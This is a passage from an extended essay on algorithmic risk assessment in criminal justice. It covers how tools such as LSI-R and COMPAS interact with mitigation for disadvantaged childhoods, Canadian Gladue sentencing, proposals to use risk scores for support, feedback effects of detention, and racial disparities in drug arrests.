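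Prison services in three Australian jurisdictions use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), and its results can also go into a report for the sentencing judge. According to Dancy's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in Australian Corrective Services*, the tool has 54 items, and a person's score rises if they have dead, absent or "uncaring" parents, money problems, poor housing or a violent relationship at home. The score also rises if they claim that the police have targeted them, so truthfully reporting unfair policing can make someone look more dangerous. In *Algorithms that predict crime are watching* (2024), Dancy writes that COMPAS covers parental divorce and childhood abuse, and that England's OASys tool counts having been a victim of domestic violence.

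Suppose the usual sentence for the burglary is 24 months. The judge would take off 6 months because the man's childhood makes him less to blame, and add 6 because the tool rates him high risk. Without the items about his childhood, the tool would have rated him medium risk.

| What the judge takes into account | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Neither effect of his childhood | 24 months |
| Only the lower blame | 18 months |
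| Only the higher risk | 30 months |
| Both | 24 months |

If both effects count, he gets the same sentence as a burglar with a happy childhood and a medium score. The score has cancelled the mitigation, and if the judge does not know what went into the score, nobody in court chose that result.

Youth has a similar double effect. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, found that age alone explained almost 60 per cent of the variation in COMPAS violence scores, far more than criminal history did. Yet American law often treats youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Slobogin worry that a judge will also hear "high risk" as a description of bad character, when the defendant may have received the label mainly for being young. The burglar could then lose his 6-month reduction, receive the 6-month increase, and serve 30 months.

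Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a fact can lower blame and raise risk, but they think it is a mistake to treat a fact that lowers blame as also raising it. They compare this mistake with *Huckaby v. Florida*, in which a trial judge accepted that a murderer's serious mental illness reduced his blame but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so gruesome. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was a result of the illness. Stevenson and Slobogin want tools to disclose which facts contributed most to a score, so that the judge can openly weigh their effects on blame and risk.

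### Punishment and choice

Disclosure would not satisfy someone who thinks a defendant's childhood should never lengthen the sentence. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, argues that the debate about equality between groups addresses only part of what is wrong with these inputs. A tool that was equally accurate for everyone could still lead courts to punish people for things they cannot influence, such as parental neglect or a relative's crimes.

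The argument draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of why choice is valuable. Prison does great damage to the people in it, so everyone has reason to want a real chance of avoiding it by behaving well. That chance also matters because it recognizes people as able to follow rules. A state that denies it to some people marks them as less capable than others. Dancy concludes that a system of punishment is justified only if people have good enough opportunities to avoid or reduce their punishment, including clear rules and a decent life within the law.

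The argument is strongest against the extra punishment that a score brings. Anyone would have served 24 months for the same burglary, and the burglar could have avoided prison by not breaking into the house. But the high-risk rating added 6 months because of his father, whom he could not choose.

Some LSI-R items do concern choices, such as belonging to a club or a church. Dancy objects to these too, because nobody should have to take up approved hobbies or drop old friends to get out of prison sooner. The objection weakens when a score leads to treatment instead of punishment, so a court could use the burglar's history to find him counselling without using it to keep him in prison.

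Choice is an imperfect test of which factors to use, however. A tool built on Dancy's principle might have to exclude age, one of its best predictors. It could still count past crimes, since they were choices, but it would then depend even more on criminal history, which Harcourt regards as a proxy for race. It would also still count early arrests that may have resulted from neglect, even though it no longer counted the neglect itself.

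### Using risk within a deserved range

Many sentencing systems try to use both desert and risk. Richard Frase's *Punishment Purposes* describes "limiting retributivism", in which desert sets upper and lower limits on a sentence, and the judge may consider other aims, including public safety, within those limits. Defenders argue that nobody can say whether a burglary deserves 23 months or 25, so a judge who uses risk to choose between them wrongs no one.

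The compromise works less well when the range is wide. Suppose the burglary deserves between 18 and 30 months, and the man's childhood lowers his range to between 12 and 24. If the judge uses risk to choose within the range, the man gets 24 months, while a low-risk burglar with a happy childhood gets 18. The man who is less to blame serves 6 months longer, although both sentences fall within their ranges.

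Slobogin (2024) would give risk a narrower role. Prisoners would leave prison at the low end of a desert-based sentencing range unless a statistical tool rated them at high risk of violent crime. The burglar would then leave after 12 months unless the tool gave him that rating. This would help most people whose disadvantages make them likely to commit minor crimes. It would not help people whom abuse has made violent, who may have the strongest claim to reduced blame.

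The legal scholar Christopher Lewis starts from limiting retributivism but reaches the opposite conclusion from most of its supporters. He argues that if we cannot know exactly what an offender deserves, we cannot be sure that existing sentencing guidelines stay within the deserved range. Punishing someone too much is worse than punishing them too little, so judges should lean towards lighter sentences. He also argues that social and economic disadvantage reduces a person's liability to punishment for most crimes. Lewis therefore concludes that when a state shortens sentences, it should start with the least advantaged prisoners. These prisoners also tend to be the most likely to reoffend, whereas risk-based sentencing starts with the lowest-risk prisoners.

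Lewis assumes for the sake of argument that the tools are reliable and that courts use them only to shorten sentences. Even so, a state that could safely shorten everyone's sentence would not have to choose whom to help first. The conclusion also depends on the premise that disadvantage reduces blame, because the other premises support lighter sentences in general without favouring anyone.

### Less blame, or no right to blame

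There are two separate arguments that injustice affects punishment. The first is that an unjust background makes the offender less blameworthy. Kelly (2023) argues in *Accountability in Criminal Justice* that background injustice mitigates individual accountability because it is plausibly a cause of crime and represents a collective failure. Kelly thinks the law does not acknowledge this.

Showing that injustice helped cause a crime is not enough to justify a lighter sentence, because every act has causes. A rich man's upbringing, for example, may help explain his frauds. The argument also depends on the claim that injustice left the offender with worse options, or less ability to act on them, than a society can fairly expect people to cope with. The burglar's case fits this description well, but it would fit less well if he had a good job and stole for excitement, even after an equally bad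 childhood.

Kelly takes the argument further than most supporters of mitigation would like. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Kelly holds that nobody deserves the social position or natural temperament that shapes their conduct, so desert is a poor foundation for criminal justice. In Kelly's view, courts should use punishment only to protect people's rights, and should make more room for restorative justice, which asks offenders to repair the harm they did. People who still base punishment on desert have to explain why bad luck should reduce blame for someone who was neglected as a child but not for everyone born with a short temper.

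The second argument concerns the state's standing, meaning its moral position to call someone to account. A cheat has little standing to reproach another cheat, even if both are equally guilty. *Injustice and the right to punish* (Duus-Otterström and Kelly, 2019) sets out two versions of this argument, one based on hypocrisy and the other on complicity. Victor Tadros argues that a state which knowingly leaves people in conditions that produce crime is hypocritical in condemning them for disregarding others. He argues that it is also complicit in their crimes, and so should be a co-defendant rather than a judge. But the charge of hypocrisy fails if the state sincerely upholds the value that the offender violated, and the charge of complicity fails if the state's injustice played no part in the crime.

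Antony Duff's version applies whatever caused the crime. He argues that people answer to a political community only if it includes them by giving them a real say in politics, a fair chance to earn a living, and equal respect. A state that seriously excludes people cannot hold them to account, even for a clear moral wrong such as assault. Duff still thinks the state may punish them, because otherwise it would fail to protect victims, who are often excluded too. But it should acknowledge what it has done to the offenders and admit that their punishment is morally flawed.

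The argument from reduced blame is easier for a judge to use, because it can support taking 6 months off a particular sentence, whereas the argument from lost standing does not indicate how large a reduction should be. Lost standing may even favour risk tools. If a state may no longer punish in order to blame, but may still restrain people to protect others, it has more reason to ask who is dangerous. Duus-Otterström and Kelly avoid part of this difficulty by allowing an unjust state to punish only acts that are morally wrong apart from the law, and only after fair procedures. That would protect someone convicted of a minor regulatory offence, but not the burglar.

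### Victims, safety and respect

The victim of the burglary may object that the man's hard childhood does not make the crime any less serious. Kelly thinks this concern explains why criminal law is so reluctant to consider mitigating facts. In *What is Justice?*, Kelly describes Sharon Patterson, who had a severe intellectual disability and withheld water from a toddler in her care to stop him from wetting the bed. The child died. The court recognised that she had not understood the danger, but it upheld her conviction for criminally negligent homicide because a reasonable person would have understood it.

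A court that convicts a defendant already tells the victim, or the victim's family, that the defendant did wrong. The judge can affirm that wrong and still give a shorter sentence because of the defendant's limits, so some reductions are compatible with the victim's right to have the wrong recognised. The objection remains, however, because victims may reasonably care how long the sentence is, and many of them grew up in the same conditions as the offender.

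Public safety is a harder problem. Suppose the burglar has a 60 per cent chance of rearrest in his first two years after release, spread evenly over that time. Releasing him 6 months early would add about a 15 per cent chance of a rearrest that prison would have prevented. Lewis replies that such estimates overstate the benefit of prison because they leave out crime inside prisons, the people who replace prisoners in illegal trades, and the damage that heavy imprisonment does to poor neighbourhoods. These are good reasons to doubt the 15 per cent figure, but they do not show that early release adds no risk, especially for a man who is violent at home.

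To avoid the conflict, *Trauma and Sentencing* proposes a sentence discount of about 25 per cent for offenders who were physically or sexually abused in childhood, but only where the discount would not endanger the public. It could go, for instance, to someone who committed a non-violent, non-sexual crime and poses no risk of committing a violent or sexual one. The restriction would make the proposal easier for a legislature to accept. But if abuse made a man violent, the restriction may deny him the discount because of the same injury that reduces his blame.

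Mitigation can also seem condescending. Most people who grow up poor do not burgle houses, and a judge who excuses one who did may imply that poor people cannot be expected to control themselves. Dancy makes a similar complaint about risk tools. Supporters can avoid the insult by saying that the defendant was able to choose but had a harder choice than other people. A defendant can also decide not to raise his childhood in mitigation, but he usually cannot keep it out of a risk score. When mitigation depends on showing that his self-control is damaged, however, the judge is describing a reduced capacity, and some defendants may prefer a longer sentence to being described that way.

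### What happened in Canada

Canada has applied this idea in law more fully than any other country. In 1996 Parliament told judges, in section 718.2(e) of the Criminal Code, to consider alternatives to prison for all offenders, with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders. Parliament was responding to the large number of Indigenous people in prison. Official commissions had traced the problem to causes that included colonialism, racism and the trauma of residential schools, according to the Library of Parliament (2020).

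The Supreme Court first interpreted the section in *R v Gladue* in 1999. Jamie Gladue, a 19-year-old Cree woman and victim of domestic violence, had stabbed and killed her common-law husband, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Gladue Case*. The court told judges to consider the background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous person before them and the kinds of sentence that suit the person's heritage. It accepted that this could mean a shorter jail term than a non-Indigenous offender would get for the same offence. LawNow observes that this was unlikely to please advocates of victims and equal justice. The court found that the trial judge had been wrong to disregard Gladue's background, but it left her three-year sentence in place.

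The judge learns about these factors from a "Gladue report", which describes the person's family and community history. De Agostini points out in *R. v. Gladue and the over-incarceration of Indigenous Peoples in Canada* that the section does not automatically shorten anyone's sentence. In 2025, England had a political dispute over whether an offender's ethnicity should be a reason to order a pre-sentence report.

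In *R v Ipeelee* (2012), blame and risk supported different sentences. Manasie Ipeelee, an Inuk man who began drinking at 11, had a history of violence when drunk. Alcohol was a major factor in his risk of reoffending, according to a summary of the Supreme Court of Canada case, *R. v. Ipeelee (M.)*. After serving six years in prison, he broke the terms of his supervision by drinking, and a judge sentenced him to three more years. The lower courts had treated protecting the public as paramount and given his background little weight. The Supreme Court called this an error and cut the sentence to one year. It explained that a shorter sentence can reflect lower blame, according to Law Times' *Courts are to take judicial notice of factors impacting aboriginal offenders*. It also held that an offender does not have to prove that his background caused the crime.

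Black offenders have made similar arguments with mixed results. In *R v Morris* (2021), Ontario's Court of Appeal heard the case of a young Black man who had carried a loaded handgun in Toronto. It held that anti-Black racism can reduce an offender's blame if it is connected in some way to his circumstances and the crime, but that it does not make the crime less serious. The court refused to apply the special provision for Indigenous people to him, and it raised his sentence from 15 months to two years less a day. Earlier that year, in *R v Anderson*, Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal had upheld a sentence served in the community for another Black man with a loaded handgun, and had endorsed reports on the impact of race and culture. In *R v Ellis* (2022), British Columbia's Court of Appeal drew on both judgments.

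The number of Indigenous prisoners did not fall as Parliament had hoped. In *Gladue* the Supreme Court noted that Indigenous people made up about 3 per cent of the population and 12 per cent of federal prisoners in 1997. Canada's federal prison ombudsman put their share of federal prisoners above 30 per cent in 2020 and at about 32 per cent in 2022, when they were roughly 5 per cent of the population. Their share of federal prisoners therefore rose from about four times their share of the population to more than six times.

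These figures show that the law has not reduced over-imprisonment as intended, but it may still have shortened sentences. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 prisoners are Indigenous. If judges cut every Indigenous offender's sentence by a fifth but courts imprison twice as many Indigenous people, there will be 1,920 Indigenous prisoners, and their share will rise from 12 to 18 per cent. Canada's figures also depend on policing, bail, parole, mandatory minimum sentences and the number of non-Indigenous prisoners. To measure the effect of *Gladue*, researchers would have to compare sentences in similar cases with and without its principles. *Rethinking the “Crisis” of Indigenous Mass Imprisonment* argues that the rising numbers are entrenched in the Canadian legal system, much as colonialism is. If so, judges could do little about them at sentencing.

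Canada is also an imperfect test of mitigation because its approach mixes two aims. Parliament wanted to reduce the imprisonment of Indigenous people as a group, which is closer to compensation, while *Ipeelee* defended shorter sentences on the basis of individual blame. These aims can diverge, because a judge could assess every offender's blame correctly and still send a disproportionate number of Indigenous people to prison if injustice has led a larger share of them to commit serious crimes.

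Australia's High Court focused more on individual blame in *Bugmy v The Queen* (2013). William Bugmy, an Aboriginal man who had grown up amid violence and alcohol abuse, threw pool balls at a prison officer and blinded him in one eye. The court declined to follow the Canadian approach because New South Wales sentencing law had no special provision for Aboriginal offenders. It held that severe childhood deprivation can reduce the blame of an offender of any race, if there is evidence that he suffered it. The effects do not fade with time, so a judge must give them full weight even when the offender has a long record. But the court added that a man whose childhood has left him unable to control his violence may also be a greater danger to the community, and it left judges to balance the two considerations in each case.

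### Could a tool record mitigating facts?

A computer could prompt judges to ask every offender about neglect, school and housing, so that they considered such facts consistently and mitigation depended less on having a diligent lawyer. Turning the answers into a score for blame would be much harder, because developers can check a forecast of rearrest against later arrests but have no record of how much blame each offender deserved.

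Judges could instead use past sentences as a guide. Vincent Chiao has proposed a program that would show a judge the sentences that colleagues gave in similar cases, without binding the judge to follow them. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this would pull judges towards the average sentence, which may not be the right one. Suppose burglars who suffered neglect deserve 18 months, but judges have given them anything from 18 to 30, with an average of 24. If the program narrows the range to between 22 and 26 months, some offenders will avoid the harshest sentences, but none will get the 18 months they deserve. If earlier judges ignored neglect, the sentences the program shows will not take it into account either.

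A more modest change would show the judge how much the childhood items add to a risk score. The burglar's report could list him as high risk with them and medium risk without them. The judge could then use the lower rating to set the length of the sentence and the full one to choose treatment. The lower rating would still include his early arrests. The change would also not show that the tool works equally well for people of every background, which was the issue when an Indigenous prisoner challenged Canada's prison risk tools in *Ewert v Canada* (2018).

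How courts handle background reports may matter more than how the tool is designed. When the burglar describes his father's violence to ask for a lighter sentence, he also discloses information that can be used to score his risk. If a probation officer can copy it onto a risk form, the report may help him at sentencing but count against him when he applies for parole. A court could forbid this and keep the report separate from the risk file. Without such a rule, a careful defence lawyer might advise him to say nothing about his childhood.

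## The case against using prediction to punish

The only reason for a lawyer to advise a client to keep quiet about a bad childhood is that a high score can put the client in prison. If the same score brought counselling or help finding a job, the client would do better to tell the probation officer everything. Some critics of risk assessment therefore think the main problem is how officials use forecasts, which neither a more accurate score nor a more lenient threshold would fix. Some of these critics would use the scores to offer help, some would use similar methods to examine the courts, and others would abandon the tools.

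### Answering risk with help

Mayson distinguishes risk from blame. Blame concerns choices a person has already made, and it can justify punishment. Risk is an estimate of what will happen if nobody intervenes, and someone can be dangerous through no fault of his own. The estimate gives officials a reason to prevent harm, but it does not entitle them to make anyone suffer. They should choose whatever prevents the most harm with the least burden, counting harm to the defendant as part of that burden.

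Jail often does badly by this standard. It keeps a person from committing crimes outside while he is there, but it is expensive and may make him more likely to offend later. Mayson would use support as the normal response and reserve detention for the few people who pose an acute threat to a particular person. Support could mean housing, training, treatment or help getting a suspended driving licence back. Faster trials would also lower the risk, because a defendant who waits two weeks has less time to miss a hearing or be rearrested than one who waits a year.

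Under this approach, a false positive does much less damage. In the two-group example, 200 members of group A have high scores but will not be rearrested. If a high score brings an offer of help, the county wastes some money on them, but they do not lose their liberty.

Mayson's best example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent crime. Judges there ask participants what they need, and volunteers help them find work or clear old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15 per cent of participants were rearrested or lost their parole, compared with 35.8 per cent of similar people outside the programme. Some of the difference may come from who joined rather than from the help they got. Mayson, who volunteered there as a law clerk, concedes that there is very little evidence about which measures reduce serious crime by individuals.

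Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, uses a thought experiment to argue that better prediction cannot solve the problem. In the two-group example, a tool that made no mistakes would give high scores to exactly the 400 people in group A and 280 in group B who will be rearrested. It would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. The court would still jail 40 per cent of group A and 28 per cent of group B, and if injustice had caused the difference, group A would suffer for that injustice a second time.

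Green calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines only the decision itself. The alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", also examines what happens before and after. Under this approach, governments should reduce the inequalities that make one group riskier and make a high score less harmful to the people who get it. If the groups had equal base rates, a tool could satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, and few people would object to a tool that couldn't if a high score did no harm.

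This changes the circumstances in which the theorem matters, but it does not help much with a dangerous defendant who is in court tomorrow. Green also says little about the people whom those 680 defendants would harm if the court released them. Some evidence supports the first of the two reforms. Patrick Sharkey and colleagues, whom Mayson cites, estimated that ten more community non-profits per 100,000 residents reduce a city's murder rate by 9 per cent. These non-profits also help neighbours who have never been arrested.

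### Choosing whom to help in Los Angeles

Officials deciding who gets scarce help face a different form of the question of fairness between groups. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a tool they built with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanours. The office wanted to offer social services instead of ordinary sentences to people who kept coming back. Its lawyers had too little time after an arrest to work out what each person needed, so they wanted to prepare plans in advance for about 150 people.

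The researchers used records from 1995 to 2017 to predict who would have a new case or jail booking within six months. At the start of 2017, the records covered 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking, and 4.4 per cent of them had a new one by the end of June. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 (73 per cent) did. The researchers then made forecasts for the second half of the year before they had the data, and 104 of the 150 had a new case or booking.

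A false positive matters little here, because the lawyers use a plan only if the person comes back. People lose out when they return and nobody has prepared a plan for them. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore judged fairness by recall, the share of a group's returning members whom the tool selects. All the recall figures are very low, since the list reached only 109 of the 18,374 people who returned, about six in every thousand.

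Choosing people purely by score left Hispanic people under-represented. The researchers considered two remedies. The first would reach the same share of returning people in every group. The second would reach a larger share in groups whose members return more often, in the hope of narrowing the gap between groups over time. It would reach 1.04 per cent of returning Black people, 0.80 per cent of returning Hispanic people and 0.66 per cent of returning white people.

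The office would have to prepare 218 plans for the first remedy or 228 for the second if nobody was to lose a place. If it kept to 150, the share of selected people who returned would fall from 72.7 to 70.7 per cent under either remedy, and three more plans would go unused. In detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected a similar adjustment to lead to more violent crime. Group thresholds are much easier to defend when a mistake wastes a lawyer's afternoon, although some people with higher scores would lose their places on the list.

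The training data also suit this purpose better than they suit bail or sentencing. Bookings are a poor record of who commits crimes, but the office wanted to know who would be booked again, whatever the reason. Rodolfa and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a measure of criminality, and they recognise that the list could do harm if the wrong agency obtained it. Police, for example, might use it to decide whom to watch.

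The study tested the forecasts but not whether the plans help people. It assumes they do, and says the office must check this regularly. If the plans do not work, the 150 people gain nothing from being selected fairly.

### When help comes with a threat

Help from a court usually comes with conditions. The Los Angeles plans could include conditional plea agreements and suspended sentences, which leave a penalty in place for people who fail. Suppose a woman facing 10 days for shoplifting agrees to six months of drug treatment instead. If she fails a test in the fourth month and serves the 10 days anyway, the programme has added to the punishment it was meant to spare her. Closer supervision also makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach.

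Mayson describes a similar pattern in "focused deterrence", in which police identify the people most likely to be involved in violence, offer them social services, and threaten them with heavier punishment for even small offences. In practice, the services tend to disappear while the threat remains. Police and prosecutors are not trained as social workers, and many divide people into good and bad.

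New York's supervised release programme relies less on threats. Social workers refer defendants to voluntary services and remind them of court dates by phone and text message, though defendants must also check in weekly or monthly. From July to September 2018, the share of participants who came to court ranged from 85 to 92 per cent across the boroughs. Mayson calls such results promising but gives no comparison group, so they do not show how well reminders alone would have worked.

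A programme that a person can refuse without penalty is different from one where missing an appointment means jail. The court should count the second kind as part of the punishment and keep the total within what the offence deserves. Otherwise a high risk score could still lengthen a sentence, with the extra time described as help.

### Looking for causes instead of suspects

Tashmia Sabera (2025) argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that officials should not use forecasts to punish or police anyone. She draws on Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals, which requires officials to regard a person's past decisions as his own and to recognise that he can reflect on his desires and choose differently in future. Adding months to a sentence because of a high score fails the second condition, since it punishes him for a choice he has not made. Sabera applies this even to someone a tool rates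 as likely to incite genocide.

Sabera does accept detention in rare cases of grave danger if the suspicion rests on what the person has done, such as preparing an armed robbery, which many countries already treat as a crime. But this exception weakens the rule, because a judge who detains a man because he bought a gun and threatened a witness is also making a prediction. Most of the PSA's factors are also things the person has done, such as earlier crimes and missed court dates. The difference is that the gun and the threat point to a particular crime, while the PSA's factors show only that people with similar records were often rearrested.

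Sabera would still let governments use algorithms to plan long-term policies against crime, provided that analysts look for causes and do not target individuals. Barabas and colleagues took a similar view in 2018. They thought machine learning was poorly suited to predicting what people will do, but useful for finding factors that researchers could then test as causes.

A good predictor of rearrest may not be a cause of it. Unemployment might predict rearrest because people without wages steal, because people lose their jobs when they are arrested, or because addiction leads to both. A jobs programme would help most in the first case and much less in the third, but a risk tool gives unemployment the same weight in all three. Finding the cause takes an experiment or a comparison between places that introduced the same policy at different times.

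Prediction can still help researchers identify possible over-policing. Some developers have found that past arrests and misdemeanour convictions predict future risk less well for Black people than for others. Mayson suggests treating such a finding as evidence that police have enforced the law too heavily in Black neighbourhoods. A city could respond by changing its patrols, without giving anyone a risk score.

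### Turning the tool on the courts

Courts pose risks to defendants as well. The United States Sentencing Commission concluded in 2017 that Black men received sentences 19.1 per cent longer, on average, than white men in similar cases. Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, built a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of an unusually long federal sentence. They started with 57,080 sentences passed in 2016 and 2017.

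Courts don't record which sentences were too long, so the researchers first had to define an excessive sentence. Their first model used facts that a judge may lawfully consider, including the offence, criminal history and any mandatory minimum, to estimate the usual range of sentences for each kind of case. They flagged a sentence if it was longer than the model's estimate of the 90th percentile for cases with the same facts. The range matters as much as the average, because an extra five years may be ordinary where sentences vary by decades but is extraordinary where everyone else got a month. The model slightly overestimated the spread, so it flagged about 6 per cent of sentences instead of 10.

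The second model used facts that should make no difference to predict the flagged sentences, including the defendant's race, sex, education and citizenship, the district where the court sat, and the party of the president who had appointed the judge. On cases held back for testing, its area under the curve was 0.64, just below the range that Northpointe reported for COMPAS. Defendants in the top fifth of scores were about four times as likely to get an unusually long sentence as those in the bottom fifth, but only about 12 per cent of the high-risk group got one.

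The first model takes current practice as its standard, so if judges punish everyone too harshly for some offence, it will flag only the most extreme sentences. It also uses criminal records as they stand and has no details of plea bargaining. The second model cannot prove that race or location caused a long sentence, because the judge may have known something missing from the data.

Meyer and colleagues point out that ordinary risk tools share many of these faults, and they ask anyone who rejects their tool to hold the others to the same standard. But the two kinds of tool do not need to be equally accurate. A mistaken warning about a sentence makes a judge reconsider it, while a mistaken warning about a defendant may put him in jail, so a forecast far too weak to use against a defendant could be good enough for reviewing a sentence.

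The tool was still a prototype in 2022. Horowitz, a data scientist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Government Technology that the team was unsure whether courts would or should use it, partly because judges might resist being told they were likely to be biased. He thought the first model might be more useful, since public defenders struggle to find out what sentences similar defendants received.

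By 2026 lawyers also had free software for finding excessive sentences. It searches prison records for people serving very long terms for less serious crimes, and its makers pass the results to public defenders and prosecutors, who can review the cases. It can also compare sentences by race to support a claim of discrimination. The search doesn't require a forecast of a prisoner's behaviour, though someone still has to decide which sentences count as excessive.

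### Giving up the tools

Other critics doubt that courts will ever use the scores mainly to help people. In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations signed a statement opposing risk assessment before trial. They wanted courts to end money bail and release most people awaiting trial, and they set conditions for places that kept the tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had long promoted risk assessment as a replacement for money bail, withdrew its support in February 2020. It concluded that the tools could not be part of a fair system because the data behind them reflected racial injustice.

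In Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate*, the law professor Ngozi Okidegbe objects that developers rely on police and court records and consult judges, but seldom ask the people whom the system has jailed. Developers can therefore miss important facts that defendants could have told them, such as why people miss court. In a Colorado audit that Meyer and colleagues cite, 28 per cent of missed court dates had little or no consequence even by the court's own standards, yet the local tool put anyone who had missed a date in the past year in a high-risk category.

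Okidegbe wants the communities most affected to help build and oversee any tool, and she thinks that without this, nobody should describe the tools as a racial justice project. Green worries more broadly that an apparently fair tool makes it seem legitimate to jail people for crimes they might commit. This effect is hard to test, and a published score might equally make detention easier to challenge, because it shows how weak the forecast was.

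### How one detention can lead to the next

Detention can also change the facts that later scores depend on. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models this with Pólya's urn, a standard probability model. A person's urn starts with one blue and one red ball. At each assessment, officials draw a ball at random. If it is blue, they treat him as high risk, for instance by detaining him, and if it is red, as low risk. They then put the ball back with k more of the same colour.

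If the urn holds b blue balls out of n, the chance of a high rating is b/n. After a high rating, it rises to (b + k)/(n + k). After a low one, it falls to b/(n + k). The number k therefore represents how much each decision affects the person's future. It need not be whole, so a small effect can count as a tenth of a ball. The table follows people who all start with a 50 per cent chance:

| Balls added each time | Chance of a second high rating after a first one | Chance of a high rating after a low one | People whose chance settles below 10% or above 90% |
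|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% | almost none |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | about 81% |

These people were identical at the start. Luck in the first few draws, and how officials responded, made some of them safe and others dangerous. An ordinary test of the tool would reveal no fault, because a person's 92 per cent chance of another high rating is real. The score can be perfectly calibrated at every assessment even though earlier assessments created the risk.

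Laufer warns that even a bias too small to detect can grow into a visible gap between groups. In the simple urn, that happens only if the bias recurs. If one group starts with a 52 per cent chance and another with 50, the average gap remains 2 points however many balls officials draw. But if officials add a ball after every draw and 2 points to one group's chance at every assessment, the gap reaches about 5 points by the eleventh assessment. Policing can be less stable. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models police who discover crime only where they patrol and send more patrols wherever they discover it, so a neighbourhood with only slightly more crime than another eventually gets all the patrols.

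The urn is a theoretical model, as Laufer says, and each draw permanently changes the odds of later ones, whereas real people tend to commit fewer crimes as they age. Laufer had earlier looked for evidence that detention has this effect in practice, in an undergraduate thesis on Philadelphia, *Compounding Injustice* (2019). Among 6,215 cases from 2011, each extra year in a person's maximum sentence was associated with about 47 more days of new prison sentences over roughly the next two years. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug offence, the figure was 34 days.

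This is weak evidence of cause and effect. The thesis controlled for the PSA's risk scores and the seriousness of the crime, but judges may have known about juvenile offences or other warning signs missing from the data. They would then have given longer sentences to people who were already more likely to return, and the higher rate of return would have looked like an effect of prison.

Stronger studies compare defendants randomly assigned to strict or lenient judges. The two groups should be alike in other ways, so later differences probably come from detention. Using this method, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) found that pretrial detention increases convictions, mainly through guilty pleas, and reduces employment. They found no net effect on future crime. In other research, however, Heaton and colleagues (2017), whom Mayson cites, found that detention on a misdemeanour charge made new charges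 within 18 months more likely. Laufer's thesis cites two studies in which detention increased rearrests after the case had ended, but also several in which prison had little or no effect on later crime.

The evidence is strongest for the link through guilty pleas, and that link is enough to produce feedback. Suppose a man pleads guilty because he is in jail and wants to go home. Even if his behaviour never changes, the PSA will count the conviction the next time police arrest him.

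### Judges without scores

Giving up the tools would not break this cycle by itself. A judge without a score still sees the conviction, and "three strikes" laws require longer sentences for people with earlier convictions. Mayson's main reply to abolitionists is that judges without a tool keep predicting but record no forecast that anyone can check. ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes because Broward County had kept the scores.

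When Laufer collected the data, Philadelphia's courts did not use the PSA for bail, and 32 per cent of Black defendants were in jail before trial, compared with 22 per cent of everyone else. Only about a third of the defendants who were offered cash bail could pay it. These figures show that a city can have a wide racial gap in detention without using an algorithm, but they do not adjust for the charges people faced, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gap came from bias. Mayson expects judges to produce more disparity on their own than tools do, but she accepts that the evidence is incomplete and that adding a score to a judge's prejudices could combine the faults of both.

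The organisations that signed the 2018 statement can reply that they never asked for a return to hunches and cash bail. If a court releases almost everyone charged with a minor offence, no one has to predict what those defendants will do. That answer covers most defendants, but not a man who has threatened to kill his wife. The judge still has to decide how likely he is to do it, and rejecting the tool changes only how the judge makes that forecast and whether anyone can check it afterwards.

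## Do arrest records show who offends?

Checking a forecast requires knowing what the person went on to do, but courts have records only of the crimes that came to police attention. The choice between correction and compensation depends on how closely those records match what people in each group do.

Researchers cannot observe offending directly, so they compare arrests with another imperfect source. People can report their own crimes in a survey, but they may lie or forget. Victims can describe an attacker, but drug sales usually have no victim to interview. Police reports include crimes that led to no arrest, but not those that nobody reported.

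### Drug arrests and drug use

The mismatch between arrests and offending is clearest for drugs. In a 2009 national survey cited in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy, 2015), 10.9 per cent of Black Americans and 8.9 per cent of white Americans reported using an illegal drug in the past month. Yet the Black arrest rate for drug offences had averaged about four and a half times the white rate since 1990. Drug selling does not explain the difference in arrests among young people. Research cited in *Racial Disparities in Juvenile Drug Arrests* (Butts, 2015) found that 6 per cent of Black youth and 5 per cent of white youth had taken part in drug selling.

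Changes over time also suggest that arrest records are a poor guide to who offends. In 1980 police arrested 160 of every 100,000 Black juveniles for drug offences, and 178 of every 100,000 white juveniles. By 1990, four years after the federal government began its "War on Drugs", the Black rate was six times the white rate. But in every year from 1975 to 2010, Black high-school seniors were less likely than white seniors to report using illegal drugs. School surveys miss people who have dropped out, so behaviour may have changed somewhat, but it is hard to believe that it changed enough to explain the gap in arrests.

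National totals cannot show whether the people police arrested were the heaviest offenders. Mitchell and Caudy therefore used a survey that followed 8,984 people, aged 12 to 16 at the start, and asked them every year about drug use, drug selling, other crimes and arrests. About 60 per cent reported a drug offence, but only about 8 per cent reported a drug arrest, according to the data archive ICPSR's *Race and Drug Arrests*. Black respondents' odds of a drug arrest were 83 per cent higher than white respondents' by age 22 and 235 per cent higher at 27, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Ojmarrh Mitchell*. Mitchell and Caudy found that drug offending, other offending and neighbourhood could not explain the disparity. They think racial bias fits the evidence best, although a survey like this cannot show why an officer made an arrest.

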